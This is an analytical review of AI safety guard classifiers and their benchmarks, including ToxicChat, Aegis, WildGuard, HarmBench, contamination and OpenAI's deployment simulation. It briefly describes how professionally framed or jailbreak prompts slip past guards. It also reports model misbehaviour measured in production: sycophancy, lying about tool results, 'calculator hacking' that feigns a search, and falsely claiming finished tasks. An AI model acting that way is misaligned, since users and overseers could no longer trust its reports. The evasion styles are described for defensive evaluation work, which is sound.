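None of this training data is chat from Roblox. Roblox (2025) says that the guard uses no proprietary data, and that relying on public and synthetic text made it easier to enlarge the training set. The company has separate classifiers for conversations between people. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open safety tools, lists one for finding serious risks in large volumes of chat and another for voice conversations. Roblox was thus able to build a strong guard without its huge supply of moderated conversation. This doesn't show that the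 chat would have been useless, because Roblox may have left it out to protect the privacy of its users, many of whom are children.

### Strong on ToxicChat, and far ahead on its own test

Roblox Guard's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.791, although it was not trained on any ToxicChat data. An eight-billion-parameter guard trained on ToxicChat had reached 0.837, so a guard can learn most of what this test requires from other collections of requests. The table compares Roblox Guard with the best of six other models on each test, and with a version trained without the synthetic examples.

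| Test set | Roblox Guard | Best other model | Without synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.791 | 0.757 | 0.748 |
| Aegis 1.0 prompts | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.894 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.849 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| XSTest | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.771 |
| OpenAI's 2022 test set | 0.703 | 0.821 | 0.492 |
| RobloxGuard-Eval (replies) | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.203 |

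Those results are less surprising because Aegis and WildGuard also supplied training data. Roblox Guard was the weakest of the seven models on OpenAI's test set and second weakest on XSTest, which checks whether a guard wrongly flags harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

RobloxGuard-Eval, Roblox's own test, has 2,872 pairs of a prompt and a reply. Staff wrote the prompts to try to provoke a model into breaking the company's rules, and three policy experts labelled each reply, finding violations in 892 pairs. Models that do well on other tests did very badly on this one. WildGuard's F1 was 0.151 and Llama Guard 3's was 0.035, while flagging every reply would have scored 0.47.

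Many of these errors come from differences in policy. Roblox restricts discussion of political figures and recent tragedies, and doesn't let people direct users to other platforms. These three categories account for 245 of the 892 violations, and most assistants have no reason to forbid such content. But another 299 violations involve illegal goods, terrorism or hate, which nearly every provider restricts. An F1 of 0.035 implies that Llama Guard 3 caught only about 2% of all violations, so it must have missed almost all of these. Perhaps Roblox has much stricter rules in these categories because children use the service. Nandwana and colleagues don't report scores by category or make clear whether the other guards received Roblox's policy.

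The table's final column shows that including a policy in the input isn't enough by itself. When trained without the synthetic examples, the same model scored 0.203 on Roblox's test, even with the policy in its input. GPT-4o, a much more capable general model, scored 0.663 without any special training. A small guard apparently needs training on a policy's categories, while a strong general model can do a fair amount with only the definitions. The researchers never retrained the model without the policy in its input, which is the obvious way to measure how much the policy contributes.

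### Slurs from forums, wrongdoing from policies

Because they were trained on forum comments, the LionGuard classifiers recognized words that general tools missed. In examples where the other tools failed, Foo and Khoo found that LionGuard recognized local terms such as "ceca", whereas the other tools seemed to do better when the offensive words were ordinary English. Tan and colleagues show requests with local slang and acronyms that get past OpenAI's moderation tool but not LionGuard 2. A developer who needs a guard for a dialect should therefore collect local comments, which will probably be more useful than translations.

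Forum comments are a poor source of harmful requests because people rarely ask each other for things like a phishing email, and moderators may delete the post if they do. Roblox could use a model to generate requests for every category in its policy, including kinds that hardly anyone had posted. However, generated requests may differ from what users type, and Roblox tested its guard on prompts from its own staff, not on messages from players.

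LionGuard 2's scores by category complicate this division. On RabakBench, its F1 was 0.726 for discriminatory text and 0.591 for illegal activity, as expected for a classifier trained mostly on comments. On BeaverTails, which is in general English, the order reversed, with 0.395 for discriminatory text and 0.612 for illegal activity. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because their base rates may differ. Still, LionGuard 2 may have learned from the forums to recognise Singapore's hate speech more than hate speech in general. Tan and colleagues can retrain the classifier in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so they could easily train a version on comments alone and report separate scores for hate and illegal activity.

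## Guards built for assistants and the prompt benchmarks that rank them

Roblox could train its guard without its own users' chat because other developers had already published large collections of labelled prompts. Meta labelled one of the earliest such collections in 2023 to train Llama Guard, but released only the model. Prompts written to an assistant are mostly a better proxy for harmful requests than social media comments, which contain few requests. However, most of these collections come from people or models trying to produce harmful prompts, and a guard that does well on one collection can do badly on another.

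### How Meta trained Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues started with prompts that Anthropic had collected from people trying to get harmful replies out of an assistant. They kept the first message of each conversation and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team labelled each prompt and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a harm category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs.

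Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 58% were about planning crimes such as theft or arson, a kind of harm mostly missing from LionGuard's forum comments and other comment datasets.

The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each training example included the list of forbidden categories. They randomly removed categories from this list, and if they removed every category that a prompt violated, they changed the prompt's label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whatever list it received, an idea that Roblox later extended.

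The table gives AUPRC for Llama Guard and two older tools on three sets of test items.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's 2022 test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard beat Perspective on ToxicChat by only 0.094 AUPRC. The lead is surprisingly small given Perspective's F1 of 0.053 in the original ToxicChat experiment, but much of that low score came from a threshold that was too high, and AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold. Llama Guard is also a far larger model, which may account for some of its lead. On these figures alone, labelled prompts would look only slightly more useful than comments.

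A second experiment provides better evidence for guards built for assistants. The researchers fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat's training prompts. Llama Guard needed only 20% of those prompts to match the plain model trained on all of them. Since both models started from Llama 2, the benefit must have come from Meta's labelled pairs, even though Meta's categories differed from ToxicChat's.

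### Scores by type of harm

Inan and colleagues also report results for each category of their own test prompts. The share of positives varies a lot between categories, so they include an estimate, based on the whole dataset, of the AUPRC that random scores would get.

| Category | Random scores | Perspective | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.19 | 0.578 | 0.857 |
| Criminal planning | 0.35 | 0.534 | 0.927 |
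| Sexual content | 0.04 | 0.243 | 0.692 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 0.07 | 0.110 | 0.944 |
| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.842 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.798 |

Perspective did best on violence and hate, and hardly better than chance on drugs and weapons. Random scores would already get 0.35 on criminal planning, so Perspective's 0.534 there is a weaker result than its similar score for hate. These results fit the prediction that the transfer gap is smaller for hate than for help with wrongdoing. Sexual content fits less well, since Perspective trailed Llama Guard by 0.45 there, compared with 0.28 for violence and hate.

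The comparison gives each classifier an unfair advantage. Llama Guard learned from the same red team that labelled the test prompts. But Perspective only had to separate each category from harmless prompts, while Llama Guard also had to separate it from other kinds of harm. Some categories are also small. A quarter of the dataset would contain about 42 prompts on weapons and 22 on self-harm.

### Training on one set of prompts and testing on another

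The 0.44 loss from training on Jigsaw comments and testing on ToxicChat includes any loss that would come from training on an outside dataset of any kind. An eight-billion-parameter guard trained on other prompts lost about a third as much, but *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* provides a closer control because its models are nearer in size to the one in the ToxicChat experiment. It introduces LEG, a guard trained to classify prompts and mark the words that make them unsafe. The researchers trained LEG separately on ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, then tested each version on all three. They did the same with classifiers that were not trained to mark words.

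The table gives F1 on ToxicChat's test prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Plain classifier, small | Plain classifier, large | LEG, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.766 | 0.745 | 0.786 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.571 | 0.612 | 0.700 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.617 |

The small plain classifier is the closest match to the model in the ToxicChat experiment. Its transfer gap was about 0.19 with either outside set of prompts, less than half the gap for comments. Its F1 of 0.57 or 0.58 was about twice the comment-trained model's 0.284. The large version of LEG trained on Aegis 2.0 had a gap of 0.09.

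The 0.25 gap between 0.19 and 0.44 can't simply be attributed to the difference between comments and prompts, because the two studies also differed in other ways. The ToxicChat researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and cut their larger datasets down, while the LEG researchers used DeBERTa, a newer model, and apparently kept their datasets whole. The two groups also tested on different releases of ToxicChat. Such differences can matter a great deal: with Aegis 2.0 as the training data and the same large base model, LEG's training method alone raised F1 by 0.09. Neither group trained the same model on both comments and another set of prompts.

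Scores for the same tool vary even more between papers. The LEG researchers list an F1 of 0.614 for OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat, which they copied from the dataset's web page, while the original ToxicChat paper reports 0.206.

A classifier's threshold can hide a performance gap between training datasets as well as create one. A smaller version of LEG had an F1 of 0.687 when trained on ToxicChat and 0.676 when trained on Aegis 2.0. But the version trained on ToxicChat had a recall of about 0.90 and a precision of 0.54. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, its F1 rose to 0.75, and most of the expected gap reappeared.

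Transfer in the other direction was no better. The large LEG model scored 0.675 on WildGuardMix when trained on ToxicChat, compared with 0.877 when trained on WildGuardMix. ToxicChat's real prompts, which came from one website, evidently could not fully replace prompts written to cover many harms.

Prompt datasets also overlap. The LEG researchers matched each test prompt to the training prompt with the most similar wording. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. About 10% of Aegis 2.0's test prompts had a near-copy (a similarity of at least 0.9) in WildGuardMix's training data, compared with 1.6% of ToxicChat's test prompts.

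Some of this overlap probably comes from shared sources. IBM began the human labelling for its guard, *Granite Guardian*, with first messages from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the kind of data Meta had used. A guard tested on "outside" prompts may therefore have been trained on some of them, or on similar ones.

### Do prompt benchmarks agree on which guard is best?

Only the order of the scores matters when choosing between guards. If several benchmarks ranked the guards in the same order, that would at least suggest that the benchmarks measure something in common.

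Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, compared twelve guards and moderation tools on several prompt sets. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two of these rankings agree. With $n$ guards and a difference $d_i$ between guard $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Applying the formula to the published F1 scores gives the following correlations. The right-hand column leaves out Detoxify, Perspective, and the OpenAI and Microsoft moderation tools.

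| Pair of test sets | All twelve | Eight guards based on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ToxicChat and WildGuard | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI's 2022 set and ToxicChat | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| OpenAI's 2022 set and Aegis 2.0 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| OpenAI's 2022 set and WildGuard | −0.06 | −0.48 |

The three sets of user prompts agreed fairly well with each other, but OpenAI's set of web and model-written text agreed with none of them. On OpenAI's set, the comment classifier Detoxify had an F1 of 0.684, slightly ahead of the 0.675 for one version of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard. On WildGuard's prompts, Detoxify scored 0.018 and the same version of Aegis Guard scored 0.785. Someone who relied on OpenAI's set could reasonably have concluded that a comment classifier was good enough.

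The rankings from the three user prompt sets agree partly because the comment tools rank near the bottom on all three. This raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between modern guards. When only the eight guards are compared, the ToxicChat and WildGuard rankings agree much less.

OpenAI's set is less isolated in two other comparisons. In the results table of *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which covers fourteen guards or settings, ToxicChat's correlation is about 0.59 with OpenAI's set but only 0.09 with WildGuard. Among the thirteen guards that Lek and colleagues tested, ToxicChat's correlation with OpenAI's set is 0.54. The isolation of OpenAI's set in the ExpGuard results therefore depends partly on which guards were compared.

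Correlations from so few guards are very uncertain. With twelve guards, a result near 0 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. For example, in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, two measures appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across eighteen.

### Strict and lenient guards

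Some disagreement between benchmarks comes from how strict a guard is rather than how well it recognises harm. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, can treat borderline messages as either unsafe or safe. The *OpenGuardrails* table gives F1 for both settings of its eight-billion-parameter version:

| Setting | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 set | Aegis | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.914 | 0.889 |
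| Loose | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.856 |

The same model had the best Aegis score in the table on its strict setting and tied for the best ToxicChat score on its loose one. Aegis's annotators evidently counted many borderline prompts as unsafe, so a lenient guard missed them. In ToxicChat, only about 7% of prompts are toxic, so a strict guard loses precision quickly because nearly every borderline flag is a false alarm.

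A developer can change a guard's strictness but can't easily change what it recognises, so it helps to measure the two separately. AUPRC partly does this. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest AUPRC, 0.905, but an F1 of only 0.690 at the standard threshold. NVIDIA's NemoGuard had a lower AUPRC, 0.820, but a higher F1, 0.768. With a better threshold, Qwen3Guard would probably have had the higher F1.

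But thresholds don't explain all the disagreement. Ranking Lek and colleagues' guards by AUPRC instead of F1 leaves the correlation between ToxicChat and OpenAI's set almost unchanged, at 0.53.

Rankings based on harmful prompts can also hide how often strict guards block ordinary users' harmless requests. Lek and colleagues ran the guards on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard, one of the best guards at finding unsafe prompts, correctly allowed 77% of them. Llama Guard 3 allowed 95%, though it did worse on most of the other tests.

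### Subjects that a guard's policy leaves out

Differences in subject matter can reverse a ranking too. *HoloAegis* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.862 on ToxicChat and 0.340 on a set of prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so ShieldGemma tended to give the harmful HarmBench prompts lower scores than the harmless ones, despite its high AUROC on ToxicChat. The paper attributes this to harms that ShieldGemma's published policy doesn't cover, such as phishing and copyright violation.

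Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of subjects in *POLY-GUARD*. They extracted rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, then had language models write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that didn't. Of the nineteen guards they tested, one based on GPT-4o did best overall on social media, while one of IBM's Granite Guardian models did best on finance, law and education.

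Microsoft's moderation tool and the older of OpenAI's two tools did poorly in every field. They did best on social media, with F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.21, and scored below 0.05 everywhere else. This is only indirect evidence about comments, because neither tool is purely a comment classifier and models wrote the test examples, but it fits the pattern in Meta's results by category.

The most extreme result comes from Choi and colleagues' own test of requests in finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. One harmful prompt is about hiding "haircuts", the finance term for reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. Detoxify had an F1 of 0.005, which means it caught roughly one harmful prompt in 400, and Perspective had an F1 of 0.003. ExpGuard, which Choi and colleagues had trained on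 similar prompts, scored 0.933, and WildGuard, which had no such training, scored 0.844.

This strongly supports the prediction that comment classifiers miss politely worded requests for harmful help. ShieldGemma's F1 was only 0.173, though, so a guard built for assistants won't necessarily catch them either. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful is about arbitrage betting, which the paper says isn't always illegal. People with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with them, but they had co-written the paper and could see the labels as they checked. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the other labels.

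### Ten guards on 145 new prompts

Guards could do well on public prompts because those prompts were in their training data or known to their developers. Young (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by running ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as company business or research. Others relied on social engineering, and a few were direct requests.

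Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. The accuracy of one Granite Guardian model fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that all ten guards did substantially worse on new prompts and that benchmark scores may be misleading.

But the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38%) were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A guard that passes nearly every prompt classifies almost all the harmless ones correctly, so its accuracy is lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

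Young also reports each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The two right-hand columns use these figures to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set, assuming it did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on the other harmless ones.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
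| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

The three strongest guards caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But Llama Guard 3 caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets, and nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of prompts.

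The small drop for Granite Guardian 3.2 is also weak evidence in its favour, because it was right about only half of the harmful public prompts and passed just 65.7% of harmless prompts. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the message instead of labelling it. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. That is possible, but a developer would have to accept wrong verdicts on about a third of harmless messages.

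### Contamination or a different kind of prompt

Contamination means a model's training data included the test items, so its score partly reflects memory. This could plausibly explain the drop, because the public prompts had been available for some time and developers do train on such collections. Choi and colleagues, for example, included 270 jailbreaks from published research in ExpGuard's training data. The guards with the highest public scores also dropped the most, as we would expect if contamination had inflated those scores.

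The other explanation is that the new prompts are a different kind of prompt. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts were jailbreaks, which often have a recognisable form, such as a long description of a character with no rules. A guard can learn that form from other jailbreaks without being trained on the ones in the test. Most of the new prompts don't have that form. Many sound like questions an honest employee might ask, and a guard that classifies only the message has no information about who sent it.

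The results by type of prompt favour this second explanation. Across the ten guards, the error rate was 96.8% on the 28 prompts with a business setting and 76.6% on the 47 with a research setting. All of these prompts were equally new, so contamination alone can't explain the difference, though it could still have raised the public scores. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that a change in the kind of prompt might explain the gap.

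The 145 new prompts are also a small sample. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for accuracy on them, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop but large enough to make the order of the guards uncertain. Several types had only ten prompts. Young wrote the prompts to test styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed, so the scores don't estimate how often guards fail on new requests in general.

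A better experiment would include both public and new requests and write each one in two ways, one blunt and one with a professional setting. If guards missed the blunt new requests much more often than the blunt public ones, contamination would be the likely cause. If they missed the professional versions of both public and new requests, the wording would be the likely cause.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar mismatch between old and new tests, but for language models rather than guards. Models' rankings on established safety tests had a correlation of −0.04 with their rankings on newly generated prompts. The paper attributes this mainly to the established tests measuring different things. Some measured whether a model refused, while others ran a moderation tool on its output.

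### HarmBench and the single score

Even without contamination, one overall score may combine unrelated abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this with methods that psychologists use on exams. They used results for 81 language models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of its datasets might measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three, including SimpleSafetyTests, the average model passed 92% to 94% of items, which leaves too little variation to study. Scores varied enough only on HarmBench, where the average was 67%.

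The researchers could use 398 of HarmBench's 400 requests. Of these, 199 are direct, 99 come with a longer context, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each reply, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

The researchers used item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and an item's difficulty together. In its basic form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

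$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, one $\theta$ per model should predict its results well. The alternative gives each model several abilities, one for each type of item.

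Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden results by log-loss, where lower is better. The best version with one ability scored 0.322, and a version with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items scored 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. Splitting the items into seven subjects instead gave 0.255, which is barely better.

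Copyright explains much of the separation. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual items correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Without the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one improved the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The improvement appeared in every repetition, but a single score for the remaining 298 items would lose fairly little.

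The overall score also made some differences between developers look larger than they were. When the researchers compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, the two groups differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately within each of the three types, the groups differed on only one. A difference on a particular request may therefore reflect how a developer's models handle copyright or context in general.

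The 81 models are not a random sample, and many share a developer and training methods. The results also depend on the two grading models and the strict pass mark. Most importantly for choosing a guard, the audit covers models that answer requests, not classifiers that label them, and nobody has shown that guards' scores on HarmBench divide in the same way.

A single harmfulness score probably still hides important differences between guards. Perspective's results ranged from respectable on hate to nearly useless on weapons, and ShieldGemma failed on harms outside its policy. A guard's average over such categories depends on how many prompts of each type the benchmark includes. In the *OpenGuardrails* table, twelve of the fourteen entries scored above 0.95 on SimpleSafetyTests, so including this easy test in an average mostly makes the guards look better and more alike.

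However, separate scores require more test prompts. HarmBench has only 25 harassment items. If a guard caught two thirds of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points in either direction, too wide to distinguish most of the guards developers would consider.

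## Conversations from real use as the test source

Prompt benchmark developers can rarely check their scores against results from real use. OpenAI can, and in 2026 it published the most direct evidence so far on whether safety tests predict behavior after release. Its studies grade its models' replies, not a guard's decisions. Evidence about guards on production traffic comes from a few other companies and is much more limited.

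### Hard conversations from production

OpenAI used to report each model's results on a fixed set of requests for disallowed content. By August 2025, its recent models responded safely to nearly all of them. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, OpenAI called the set "relatively saturated" and announced a harder replacement, the Production Benchmarks.

The new benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble production data, many with several rounds of messages. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly. The model under test writes a reply, another language model checks the reply against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that pass.

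The table gives two models' scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last column shows how often GPT-5.4's replies to real users failed, as measured in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

| Category | GPT-5.4, benchmark | GPT-5.5, benchmark | GPT-5.4, failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | 110.2 |
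| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.971 | 0.979 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 0.831 | 0.846 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.000 | 0.993 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment conversations in the benchmark but on only 0.063% of real ones. The benchmark rate is more than 300 times higher mainly because OpenAI chose the benchmark conversations for their difficulty, and most users never send anything like them. OpenAI warns that the benchmark's error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

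The benchmark still gives a fair idea of where GPT-5.4 fails most. Ranking the nine categories by benchmark failures and by real failures gives a Spearman correlation of 0.78. However, GPT-5.4 passed every benchmark conversation on non-violent wrongdoing, but 11 in every 100,000 of its real replies helped with such wrongdoing.

OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score for hate to a labelling problem. Chu and colleagues had counted requested translations of hateful text as failures, although OpenAI's policies allow them. Researchers who test models on conversations from real use therefore still have to decide what counts as harmful.

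The benchmarks also change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges the hate and harassment categories, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on every safety evaluation. Both warn against comparing their scores with those in earlier cards.

The GPT-5 card contains a rare direct comparison between a fixed test and live traffic. It covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The fixed test therefore predicted the improvement well, but this is one comparison for one fault, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower a similar score.

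### How deployment simulation works

Hard cases can't tell a developer how often a new model will fail in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast that rate by replaying real conversations with a model before its release. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
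2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and have a language model grade every reply. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The researchers measured error as a ratio. If the forecast is $\hat{r}$ and the real rate is $r$, the error is

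$$\max\left(\frac{\hat{r}}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat{r}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies therefore has an error of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or help with wrongdoing, and nine covered the model's own conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

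### How good the forecasts were

The simulation by Williams and colleagues was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while scores on the Production Benchmarks moved in the same direction as the real rate in 7 (54%).

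Three of the benchmark's six errors concern extremism. Every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score there, so the benchmark couldn't register a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the benchmark in 7, which is too small a difference to prove much. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the benchmark in 16.

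Across 60 category-model pairs, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. However, some failures are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. From the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation works out at about 0.88, while reusing the previous model's real rates gives about 0.87.

The researchers' own test led to the same conclusion. They had predicted that the simulation would forecast more accurately than an assumption of no change between models. Its forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, with no significant gain overall (p = 0.66). They were also better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, selecting the categories that changed most puts a "no change" forecast at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before release which categories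 those will be.

The simulation also gave better rate estimates than the Production Benchmarks in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. The forecasts for disallowed content were closer, and the worst of them, for extremism, was off by a factor of about 3.5. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

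To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages then came from conversations with the same model, so any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main difference was that they had generated the replies with a different system from the one used in production. They have since corrected this. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

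The results also depend heavily on measurement details. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would count as harassment. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although its comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment. OpenAI had changed its simulation method between the two forecasts, so most of the drop probably has nothing to do with the models. The change also made it impossible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly.

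### WildChat as a stand-in

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could use WildChat, a public dataset, instead. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

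Sheahan and Carroll took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the failure rates with those in production. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could plausibly be from 1 to 110. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to predict an exact rate.

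The typical error was much smaller than that range suggests. For the three models that Williams and colleagues studied with both sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agentic work as in the other categories. In agentic work, a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The larger errors are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The six categories cover faults such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They don't include hate, sexual content or help with wrongdoing, so WildChat looks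 more useful for studying harmful requests in ordinary chat than the figure of 37 suggests. This doesn't extend to requests for an agent to do something harmful, because WildChat has few conversations of that kind.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and their rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation doesn't establish predictive validity, because the researchers had no production traffic from the other developers to compare with. Both tests may be detecting the same ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse.

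### From replies to guards

A guard that screens requests labels a message before the assistant replies, so it can be tested on stored messages. This avoids having to generate new replies under realistic conditions, which is where OpenAI's largest errors arose. The main remaining risk is that future messages will differ from the stored ones. Such changes had a fairly small effect in OpenAI's study, which is encouraging for guards. However, the study measured that effect through failures in replies, so an increase in requests that the model always refuses wouldn't have shown up.

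Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates typically varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but the finding suggests that developers should test a guard often and on recent messages.

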